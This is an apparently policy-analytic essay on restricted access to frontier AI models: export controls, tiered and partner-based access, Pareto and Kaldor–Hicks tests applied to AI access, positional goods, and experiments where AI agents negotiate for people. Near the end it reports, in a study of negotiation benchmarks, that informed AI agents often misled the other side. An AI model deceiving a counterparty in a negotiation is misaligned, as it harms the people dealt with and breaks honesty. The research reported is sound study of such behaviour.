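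By June, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. At most about one in a thousand had access. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on, and it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This makes the restriction less unfair, because people without access still benefit from the partners' repairs. A small firm that uses Windows, for example, is safer when Microsoft repairs it. But repairs to other companies' code don't fix the payment system that a bank wrote for itself, and the bank will face attackers with better tools when the capability spreads.

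The case for a head start is therefore good for widely shared software, but much weaker for organisations with their own software. Those organisations need access themselves, or help from someone who has it.

### Telling defenders from attackers

Nationality is a poor way to identify attackers. The June letter cut off allied governments and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but in principle allowed access to any American criminal. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), former acting commerce secretary Cameron Kerry objects that this treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to treat the United States the same way.

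Choosing particular organisations is more precise but still difficult. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Even a genuine defender can have owners, suppliers or staff who might pass on what it learns.

Selection also favours large companies, which are easier to vet and have more contacts in government. RUSI notes that trusted-partner status can be commercially valuable, so a security decision also gives some firms an advantage over competitors. OpenAI's approach of verifying whoever applies is fairer to small firms, since a two-person security firm can qualify. But a verified person can still misuse a model, so both companies also monitor use. Anthropic, for example, keeps usage data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default.

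Another approach is to block dangerous requests, whoever makes them. Anthropic does this with Fable, whose classifiers stop most cybersecurity work, including much that is harmless. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. Under this approach, the public has some requests refused but gets nearly everything else the model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

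Tiered access combines these approaches. The public gets a filtered model, verified professionals get fewer restrictions, and closely vetted organisations get the fewest. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for this, such as matching the vetting to the risk and controlling where people use the model. Its main concern is accountability: who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what someone placed in the wrong tier can do about it.

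Tiered access seems to be the best answer to the selection problem because mistakes do less harm. A defender whom the developer wrongly rejects loses a few capabilities, whereas under the June letter everyone lost the whole model.

None of this justifies keeping models from the British institute. Nobody suggested that its staff might attack anyone, and it was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The American official argued for protecting American systems before British ones, which is a matter of rivalry between states. Chatham House argues in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis.

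### Whether restrictions end

The record for individual models is encouraging. Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model 63 days after announcing that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general use. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the dispute over British testing lasted less than three weeks. The price of the restricted models also fell, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

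But developers keep releasing new models with new restrictions. If a developer releases a model every three months and restricts each one for three months, the excluded users are always one model behind, even though no single restriction is long. Something like this has happened with Mythos. Anthropic released four versions in 2026, and the public has never had one without the extra safeguards.

The policy writer Anton Leicht forecasts that security, scarce compute and state interest will together make restricted access normal. These factors could reinforce one another. A security concern is a reason to limit who gets a model. A developer with too few chips loses little revenue by turning customers away, because others will buy the capacity. A government that controls the list of users can trade access for things it wants from companies and allies. Solving any one of these problems might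 not end the restriction.

Some of the year's events fit this forecast. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, subscribers on most plans could spend only half their weekly usage limit on it, and after a week they had to pay for it with usage credits. Anthropic did not explain the cap, but a shortage of compute is a plausible reason. The dispute over British testing showed that the US government would restrict a model for reasons other than the danger its users posed.

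Other evidence counts against the forecast. Developers want customers, and restrictions encourage other countries to seek alternatives. Kerry reports that about 46 governments are funding some 135 projects to build AI under national control. The US government also wants to export American AI, which is difficult if foreign buyers expect to lose access suddenly. Competition also limits how long a restriction can be useful. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

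So far, Leicht's forecast looks right about the most dangerous cyber and biology capabilities, which have been restricted all year. It looks too pessimistic about general ability, because the public version of Anthropic's latest model is nearly as good as the restricted one at most things. That could change if a future model's dangerous abilities are harder to separate from its useful ones.

### Tests for a fair restriction

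Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asks for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The argument for restricted release implies five more specific tests.

Whoever restricts a model should publish the criteria for getting access. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out in public when regulators may demand access to a model and evaluate it. There is good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the requirements for becoming a trusted partner, and an applicant such as a hospital can work towards meeting those if it knows what they are.

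A restriction should also have an end date. The June letter had none, and the executive order limits the government's own preview to 30 days but not how long access can be limited to trusted partners. A sensible rule would let a restriction expire unless the government or developer shows that it is still needed, for example because important repairs are unfinished. If attackers can already get the same capability from an open-weight model, keeping it from defenders does little good.

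A government that withholds a model should give its reasons to the people affected, and someone independent should check those reasons. According to Anthropic, the June letter contained no details of the security concern, and the government described the jailbreak only verbally. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Some evidence has to stay secret, but officials can show it to a reviewer with a security clearance.

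Giving reasons for withholding a model is of limited use if those denied access cannot appeal. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", and the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, did sue over the June letter.

Its case raises the question of whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had for years advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that foreign developers could copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers, but finds this a stretch because the user never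 receives the model's weights or code. The government seems to have had the weaker legal argument, but a lawsuit is a slow remedy for an 18-day shutdown. A technical panel that could decide within days would serve a rejected applicant better, and both developers and excluded users should be able to appeal.

The last test is whether the benefits reach the people left out. Glasswing did reasonably well. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days, and anyone who uses the repaired software benefits. OpenAI offered free security scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects. The June shutdown did much worse. For two weeks, every defender who had been using the models lost access to them, while attackers still had other models that could do what the Amazon researchers had reported.

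## Gains for everyone: the Pareto test

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Such a change is hard to oppose. A situation is Pareto efficient when no such change is possible, so helping one person means hurting another. Pareto efficiency has little to do with fairness. If one company owned all the world's compute and had a use for every chip, that distribution would be Pareto efficient, because taking away even one chip would hurt the company.

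The Pareto test looks uncontroversial because nobody has a selfish reason to vote against a Pareto improvement, and nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Economists particularly value the second feature. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that most economists gave up measuring different people's happiness on a common scale during the twentieth century because no one had found an accepted way to do it.

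### An invented example

The table gives invented figures for a population of 1% insiders (staff at developers and their trusted partners), 19% paying users and 80% everyone else. It measures access per person in hours of work a month by an AI agent of fixed quality.

| | Insiders | Paying users | Everyone else | Population average | Ratio of top to bottom | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
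| Today | 100 | 20 | 5 | 8.8 | 20 | 95 |
| Policy A | 400 | 40 | 8 | 18.0 | 50 | 392 |
| Policy B | 150 | 40 | 12 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 138 |
| Policy C | 20 | 20 | 5 | 8.0 | 4 | 15 |

Policy A might give insiders priority in new data centres, and Policy B might reserve much of the new capacity for a free service. Policy C limits insiders to the access a paying user gets and leaves the spare capacity idle.

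A and B are Pareto improvements on today because all three groups gain. C fails the test because insiders lose 80 hours each and nobody gains. Some philosophers think C would still be better than today in one respect.

The test cannot rank A against B. Each insider would lose 250 hours in a move from A to B, and everyone else would lose 4 hours each in a move from B to A, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. This is a serious limitation, because a government that could adopt either policy has to choose between them, and the fact that everyone gains under A is no reason to prefer it to B.

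### Which gap is widening

Policy A widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, both as a ratio and in hours. Policy B cuts the ratio from 20 to 12.5 but increases the absolute gap from 95 hours to 138, so whether it widens the gap depends on the measure, as with American and Thai adoption rates.

Economists disagree about incomes for the same reason. In a column on the economics site VoxEU, Finn Tarp and his co-authors report that the worldwide Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, fell from 0.739 in 1975 to 0.631 in 2010, while absolute inequality rose dramatically.

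Most economists measure inequality in relative terms, which assumes that multiplying everyone's income by the same number leaves inequality unchanged. In *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, Ravallion (2018) doubts that the public widely shares this assumption.

But a rule against widening absolute gaps would be very demanding. To raise everyone else from 5 hours to 12 without widening the absolute gap, a policy would have to limit insiders to 107. The VoxEU column makes a similar point about poverty. Over a billion people escaped it in forty years, which the column describes as hard to imagine without a rise in absolute inequality. Someone who objects to Policy B because it widens the gap has to explain why the absolute gap matters more than the ratio. An objection to Policy A doesn't depend on which measure is used.

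### When the winners could pay the losers

Most real policies hurt someone. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. Feldman quotes Kaldor's view that whether to compensate the landowners was "a political question".

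The Kaldor–Hicks test can rank A against B if people can transfer hours to one another. When a group of 100 people moves from A to B, the one insider loses 250 hours, and the 80 people in the largest group gain 320 between them. B passes the test because the 80 could restore the insider to 400 hours by each giving back a little over 3, and each would still have almost 9 instead of 8.

However, B wins only because it supplies more hours in total. If A had given insiders 500 hours instead of 400, its total would have exceeded B's and A would have won, even though everyone else would still have had only 8 hours.

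The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose a hospital and a law firm share some AI capacity. One plan gives the hospital two daytime slots and the firm one night slot. Another gives the hospital one daytime slot and the firm two night slots. Both organisations would rather have one slot of each kind than two of the kind they have.

If they switch to the plan with more night slots, the firm could give its extra slot to the hospital. The hospital would then have one of each, which it prefers to two daytime slots, and the firm would be no worse off, so the switch passes. But switching back also passes, because the hospital could give its extra daytime slot to the firm. Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes and the reverse change fails.

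A more basic objection is that the winners may never compensate the losers. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, criticize economists for defending free trade by its total gains while many workers suffered lasting harm. Passing the Kaldor–Hicks test is a good reason to set up compensation. Without compensation, passing the test shows only that the winners gained more than the losers lost.

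### Compared with what?

Whether a policy makes people better off depends on the baseline we compare it with. The table above uses today's access. But access would probably have grown without either policy, since older capabilities get cheaper. Suppose that by next year insiders would have had 130 hours anyway, paying users 30 and everyone else 10. Compared with that baseline, Policy A leaves 80% of people with 8 hours instead of 10, so it is no longer a Pareto improvement.

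Another possible baseline is an equal split. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out that private AI innovations build on publicly supported research, so society should share in the surplus. This weakens the assumption that today's shares are a neutral starting point, though it doesn't establish a claim to equal shares.

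| Baseline | Does everyone gain under A? | Does everyone gain under B? |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Yes | Yes |
| What would have happened anyway (130, 30, 10) | No | Yes |
| Equal split of today's hours (8.8 each) | No | Yes |
| Equal split of the policy's own hours (18.0 or 18.7 each) | No | No |

The last row assumes that companies would build just as much capacity if they had to share it equally, which is doubtful.

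The best baseline for measuring a policy's effects is what would have happened without it. Comparing against today's conditions instead would count progress that was coming anyway as a benefit of the policy. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so it has to be estimated, and the developer proposing the policy may have both the best data for the estimate and an interest in keeping it low. An equal split is a better baseline for judging whether the starting shares were fair.

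The June shutdown shows how much the result of the Pareto test can depend on the date used for comparison. When the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, nobody lost access, so the change was a Pareto improvement on 30 June. Compared with the day before the shutdown, however, foreign Glasswing partners had lost Mythos 5. A government that takes something away and returns part of it can therefore truthfully describe the return as a gain for everyone.

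The baseline also determines how much compensation the losers get. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which some workers compete with AI and others help build it. As AI gets more productive, total output rises but the workers who compete with it earn less. In a simple version of their model, the two groups are equally large and start on equal pay. If AI becomes 50% more productive after firms begin to adopt it, the competing workers lose a third of their pay and the builders' pay rises by half.

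A 22% tax on the builders would bring the competing workers back to their old pay. A 28% tax would share the gains equally, leaving both groups about 8% better off. Either tax would produce a Pareto improvement on the economy before AI. The tax needed to protect the workers' old pay eventually falls as the builders get richer, but the tax needed for equal gains keeps rising as long as the gap in market pay widens.

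### When more access makes people worse off

The invented example counts hours of access, but people can gain access and still end up worse off. A translator's free access might rise from 5 to 12 hours a month, yet she could lose income because her clients also get more hours and stop hiring her. That loss is separate from any harm in having less than others, which the next section covers.

Korinek and Stiglitz explain why technical progress doesn't automatically benefit everyone. In their model, machines are perfect substitutes for workers. More machines raise output, but they also make labour more plentiful, which lowers wages and raises the return on capital.

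Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 workers, output is 100, and workers and the owners of capital get 50 each. Now add machines that do the work of 44 more people. Output rises to 120, but workers' total pay falls to 41.7, while the owners of the original capital get 60 and the owners of the machines get 18.3. Ignoring the cost of the machines, the two groups of owners gain 28.3 in total and the workers lose 8.3.

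A transfer of 8.3 would restore the workers' pay and leave the winners 20 ahead, so everyone could gain, but only if someone makes the transfer. Korinek and Stiglitz consider it rational for workers to resist a technology if they lose from it and get too little compensation.

Compensation can cost the winners more than the losers receive, because taxes may discourage work or investment. In this example, a transfer could leave both sides better off only if each unit the workers received cost the winners less than 3.4 units. Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly optimistic about this cost because the owners of existing capital have done nothing to earn their windfall. Taxing it need not discourage work or investment, provided the government can tell old capital from new.

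They also answer people who see compensation as interference with the market. If everyone could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be a worker or an innovator, most people would have insured themselves against losing their livelihood to a new technology, and the winners would now be paying the losers under contract. Nobody could buy this insurance, so redistribution does what a perfect market would have done. This seems right, although it doesn't settle how much cover people would have bought.

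Compensation is harder across borders. In discussing trade, Korinek and Stiglitz note that only transfers between countries can undo losses abroad. The same applies to AI. The United States can tax its own AI companies and spend the money on displaced American workers, but a displaced translator in Manila has no claim on that money.

Governments could instead try to steer companies towards developing technologies that raise the demand for labour. According to *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), this is most useful where the safety net is inefficient, but redistribution becomes the better policy once labour has lost enough of its economic value.

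In the cases so far, somebody has always gained enough to compensate the losers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a case in which wider use of AI can harm owners as well as workers. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces what people spend on its industry's products. The firm keeps all the savings on wages, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

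Suppose AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, and each replacement costs the industry sales worth 35% of the wage. In an industry of ten firms, the firm that automates saves 70% of the wage and loses sales worth only 3.5% of it, so every firm automates too much. With these numbers and very many firms, the model implies that firms automate twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. They end up with no more profit than if none had automated, and their former workers are poorer.

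This result is theoretical and depends on displaced workers losing income and on owners spending less of their gains than workers would have. If displaced workers quickly found equally well-paid jobs, the effect would disappear. The result still shows that greater AI use in every firm is not evidence that anyone is better off.

### How a socially minded company would price AI

An AI company could try to limit job losses through the price it charges. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper, work out how a company that cared about welfare would do this. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They start from the standard rule for a company without competitors that wants as much profit as possible:

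(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. If ε is 4, for example, a quarter of the price is profit over that cost. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M, which reflects the company's aims:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. Concern for total welfare lowers M, because cheaper AI gives more people access to it. Concern for stable jobs raises M, because expensive AI replaces less human work. Concern about inequality can raise or lower M, depending on whether the AI competes with poor or rich workers.

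Lehr and Restrepo then calculated prices for AI that could do each of 525 American occupations at half the cost of a human. The table converts their results into prices for AI work that costs the company $10 an hour to supply and replaces human work that used to cost $20.

| The company's aims | Price at launch | Price after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Profit and total welfare | $11.50 | $12.00 |
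| Profit, welfare, equality and stable jobs: AI for low-paid occupations | $13.30 | $12.00 |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stable jobs: AI for high-paid occupations | $11.50 | $12.00 |

The company that cares only about profit raises its price over time, because workers leave the occupation and stop competing with its AI. The company with the broadest aims starts with a high price where its AI would displace low-paid workers, then lowers the price as those workers move to other jobs.

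Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a company with a lot of market power does the most good by not using it, except possibly in the very short run. A monopolist's high price already protects workers at consumers' expense. Raising the price further would harm consumers considerably and protect workers only slightly more.

Inequality has little effect on these prices. The average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, because many cashiers live with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no earnings that AI could reduce. Keeping AI expensive to protect cashiers is therefore an ineffective way to help the poorest households.

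The conclusion depends on how much competition there is. If rivals have already pushed prices close to cost, a further cut adds little to total welfare, and protecting jobs becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. A good safety net strengthens the case for cheap AI because it reduces the harm from losing a job.

The model fits frontier AI imperfectly. It assumes that a company can always supply more at the same cost, but a developer whose chips are all in use can't expand access by cutting its price. It would have more customers than it could serve and would have to ration access by other means, such as usage limits. The advice works better when capacity is plentiful.

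Moving from a high price to a low one is not a Pareto improvement either, because the company loses profit and the workers it competes with lose wages. Lehr and Restrepo add up gains and losses, assuming that the company will give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the whole economy. This is closer to the Kaldor–Hicks test, and a displaced cashier can still end up worse off.

### Losers hidden by averages and by time

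Under Policy B, the average for everyone else rises from 5 hours to 12. The average would also be 12 if 60 of those 80 people rose to 15 hours and the other 20 fell to 3, perhaps because a provider had withdrawn a cheap older model that worked well in their language. Three groups would appear to have gained, even though a fifth of the population had lost.

Korinek and Stiglitz accept that if we count every individual, clear Pareto improvements are very hard to find. They recommend looking at groups large enough to matter politically or economically, with a safety net for individuals who lose. This is sensible, because a rule against harming anyone would forbid launching a better chatbot that took customers from a rival. But whoever defines the groups also decides which losses are hidden in the group averages. An assessment of an access policy should therefore report how many people in each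 group lost, and how much.

Averages over time can hide losses too. Suppose a policy cuts everyone else from 5 hours to 3 for two years, then gives them 12 for the next eight. Their average over the decade rises to 10.2 hours, but a student who needed the hours for a course in the first two years is worse off.

With jobs, the wait can be much longer. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4% of workers leave an affected occupation each year, so half are still there after 17 years. Korinek and Stiglitz say the first industrial revolution may have been a case where a generation of workers suffered before almost everyone's wages rose. They add that workers have little reason to believe innovators who promise to share their wealth once they are rich enough.

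Compensation therefore has to start early, when there may be less money to pay for it. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, its profits early in adoption are too small to cover displaced workers' losses. A tax on the company's profits would eventually be enough, but at first the government would also have to tax the workers whose pay AI has raised.

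## Relative standing: when another's gain is one's own loss

A tenant suing her landlord might get twice as much help from AI as she did last year and still be more likely to lose, because the landlord's lawyers now get ten times as much. Her access has improved, but her relative standing has fallen. Relative standing is how much a person, firm or state has compared with others. The Pareto test of the four options leaves this out because it counts only each group's own hours.

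### Three reasons to care what others have

Some people mind when others have better access to AI, even if their own access has not changed. Someone with a free chatbot account may become less satisfied with it after learning that a colleague has unlimited use of a better model. This can take the form of envy or a wish for status.

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Its holder can therefore lose when others get more of it, even if the holder feels no envy. For example, a polished cover letter helped applicants get interviews when few could write one, but employers learn to ignore the polish once anyone can generate one.

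In a direct contest, such as the tenant's lawsuit or an auction, two sides want the same thing and the better-equipped side tends to win. The loss comes from a particular opponent's equipment, and what everyone else has makes no difference.

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976 without defining it clearly. According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025), Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Masters, unspoilt landscapes and leadership jobs. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later used the term in a sense close to the definition above, for goods whose value depends on how much of them the holder has compared with others, such as education and legal representation.

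Hirsch's goods are often prizes, and people use Brighouse and Swift's goods to compete for them. For example, a law firm has a limited number of partnerships, and better AI helps a lawyer get one. As long as chips are scarce, frontier AI is also one of Hirsch's goods.

### Putting relative standing into a formula

A simple formula covers both minding and positional goods:

value = own access ÷ (average access)^α

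The exponent α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much relative standing matters. If α is 0, only a person's own access counts. If α is 1, only the ratio of their access to the average counts, so doubling everyone's access benefits no one. If α is 0.5, doubling everyone's access raises its value to each person by 41%.

In the invented example, average access is 8.8 hours a month today, 18.0 under Policy A and 18.7 under Policy B. The table shows how much each group gains or loses in value compared with today.

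| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: insiders | +300% | +180% | +96% |
| Policy A: paying users | +100% | +40% | −2% |
| Policy A: everyone else | +60% | +12% | −22% |
| Policy B: insiders | +50% | +3% | −29% |
| Policy B: paying users | +100% | +37% | −6% |
| Policy B: everyone else | +140% | +65% | +13% |

A group's welfare falls when its access grows by a smaller factor than g^α, where g is the growth factor of average access. Under Policy A, average access grows 2.05-fold, while access for everyone else, who make up 80% of the population, grows 1.6-fold. Since 2.05^0.66 is about 1.6, these people are worse off if α is above about 0.66. The policy can therefore increase everyone's access and still reduce most people's welfare, even if nobody loses a job to AI.

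Policy B can also make insiders worse off. Their access grows 1.5-fold while the average grows 2.125-fold, so they lose if α is above about 0.54. If α is 0.6, all three groups gain under Policy A but insiders lose under Policy B. Policy A would then pass the Pareto test and Policy B would fail it, even though Policy A has a much wider gap and a wider ratio between groups. Including relative standing in welfare doesn't automatically favour equality, because people at the top can lose relative standing too.

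These thresholds depend on whom people compare themselves with. The formula uses the average for the whole population, which insiders raise even though they are only 1% of people. If insiders had stayed at 100 hours under Policy A, everyone else would have lost only if α were above 0.88. If everyone else compared themselves only with one another, their average would grow exactly as fast as their own access, and they would gain at any α below 1. A freelance translator may be in this position when competing with other freelancers, but not when competing with a large agency.

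### Winning and losing contests

Economists often assume that in a contest, a side with x units of some resource beats a side with y units with probability x/(x + y). Equal sides each win half the time, and a side with three times more resources than its rival wins three times in four. The table applies this formula to the hours in the example.

| Chance of winning | Today | Policy A | Policy B |
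|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else against insiders | 4.8% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| Paying users against insiders | 16.7% | 9.1% | 21.1% |
| Everyone else against paying users | 20.0% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

Everyone else has 60% more access under Policy A than under Policy B but wins less than half as often against insiders. Paying users get 40 hours under both policies, but their chance of beating insiders is more than twice as high under Policy B.

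Only the ratio between the two sides' access matters here, so extra access for both can be pure waste. Suppose two firms are competing for a $100,000 contract and each spends $5,000 on AI. If both double their spending, each still has a 50% chance of winning, but together they have spent another $10,000. Hirsch thought much of the competition for positional goods was wasteful in this way. For example, applicants study longer to get jobs that earlier applicants got with less schooling.

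Harry Brighouse (2004), in *More on Positional Goods*, summarises an argument he made with Swift that taking a positional good away from the better off can improve the absolute position of others, even if nobody receives what was taken. Policy C, for example, which cuts insiders to 20 hours and helps nobody directly, would raise everyone else's chance against insiders from 4.8% to 20%. On this view, even someone who objects to people being badly off, but not to inequality itself, has a reason to equalise positional goods. Cass calls this the "convergence thesis" and doubts that it holds in a range of cases.

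Tyssedal rejects the argument with an example of ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. Shrinking the gaps in education without changing anyone's rank doesn't change who gets the jobs. If everyone's education were equal, there would still be only three jobs. Employers would have to choose in some other way, and the people who lost before might lose again.

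The disagreement depends largely on how the contest works. If the top-ranked candidate always wins, as in the jobs example, narrowing the gap doesn't help the weaker side until the gap closes, but it helps straight away if the stronger side is only more likely to win. Lawsuits and negotiations seem closer to the second kind of contest, since a weaker side with a good case sometimes wins. But Tyssedal is right that redistributing equipment doesn't create more prizes, so whatever everyone else wins under Policy C, insiders lose.

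### How much people mind

The size of α depends partly on how people feel about being behind. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Harvard Magazine reports that 48% preferred the world where they earned less but were ahead of others.

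With the formula, we can use that choice to estimate α roughly. Your own income is twice as high in the second world and other people's is eight times as high, so the first world is better only if 8^α is more than 2, which requires an α above one third. About half the respondents therefore had an α above one third. We can't tell from their answers how many were above 0.66, the level at which Policy A would leave most people worse off. A survey could test this by keeping the first world the same and changing the second so that others earn about $72,000.

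In another survey experiment, Alpizar and colleagues (2005) estimated that about 45% of the benefit of a higher income comes from the rise in relative income. That corresponds to an α of 0.45, at which every group would gain under both policies.

People care more about their relative standing in some things than in others. The Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa* quotes work by Solnick and Hemenway in which attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time was the least positional. In a later survey, health and safety were among the least positional. Access to AI is more like intelligence than like holiday time, so people may mind quite a lot about having less of it than others, but this is only an analogy.

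A serious weakness of the income result is that respondents had to choose between being ahead and being behind. When Celse (2012) repeated the survey in *Is the positional bias an artefact?* with an added option in which everyone had the same, most people chose it. Many who seemed to want to be ahead may therefore only have wanted not to be behind. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* goes further and argues, from new surveys and people's actual choices, that people care about real income and aren't made worse off by others' higher incomes.

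*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) avoids the problem of imaginary worlds by using evidence from people's lives. It compares how happy 8,944 people in American couples said they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, with average earnings in their area. The interviews took place from 1987 to 1994. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this implies an α close to 1.

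Applying that number to AI would be a mistake. The study followed the same people over several years, which makes it less likely that the result arose because unhappy people moved to rich areas, but it is still a correlation. Rich neighbours bid up house prices, so part of the effect could come from competition for homes rather than envy. AI use is also less visible than a neighbour's car or kitchen, since few people know how many agents a bank is running.

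### When agents bargain with each other

Researchers can measure the effect of unequal AI more directly by changing only one side's model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent got $100 to spend, then posted listings and haggled with the other agents on Slack without checking back with that person.

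The researchers ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged goods based on the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given an average price of $20.05 and a median of $12. The same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

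The price effects are a good example of positional value. By these estimates, if a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's switch would raise the price by $2.68 and the buyer's would lower it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. Neither side would gain much on the price, and both would be paying for a more expensive model. Some of the extra deals, however, may have been useful trades that a weaker agent would have missed, which would benefit both sides.

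The participants didn't seem to notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Envy can't explain a loss that people don't notice. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal it either, so a regulator would need price data to tell whether people with weaker agents were getting worse deals.

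Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most on unequal AI, although the sample was a small group of volunteers who work for an AI company. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. The participants' bargaining instructions mattered less than the model. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

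An earlier benchmark, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had nine models negotiate over products from a set of 100, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bought from weaker ones, sellers received 7% to 14% less than when DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides. When the weaker models were the buyers, they paid 1% to 2% more.

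Those percentages are shares of the price, so the effect on a seller's profit can be much larger. A shop with a 20% margin that accepts 14% less loses 70% of its profit. The benchmark included some very weak models, such as GPT-3.5, so the figures may overstate the gap between today's free and paid tiers. But Zhu and colleagues found that within one family of models, larger versions generally got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers.

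Some of the harm from a weak agent doesn't depend on relative standing. The smallest model in the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, against less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. A buyer who can't afford the purchase is worse off whatever model the seller has. Every user could have an agent that stays within budget, but a buyer and seller can't both get a better price.

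### When an advantage doesn't help

Two 2026 studies of information advantages suggest that the contest formula is too simple, because a better-equipped agent can fail to use its advantage. If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2, they have a $1 surplus to divide. Game theory predicts that someone who knows the other side's limit will capture most of that surplus.

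*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that the less informed side got more of the surplus in all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The same model played both buyer and seller, with 80 trials in each condition. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, the buyer got 58% to 70% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew them, the seller got 62% to 68%. The uninformed agents often opened with offers beyond the other side's limit. The informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. They often misled the other side, but this didn't get them a better price.

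Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for car sales in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had agents negotiate ten terms at once, including price, colour and warranty, and gave some agents a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They scored each agent's outcome from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. Giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's average score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044.

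The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities. They used this knowledge mainly to accommodate the other side, and seldom asked for anything of similar value in return. Requiring each agent to name something it wanted before every concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

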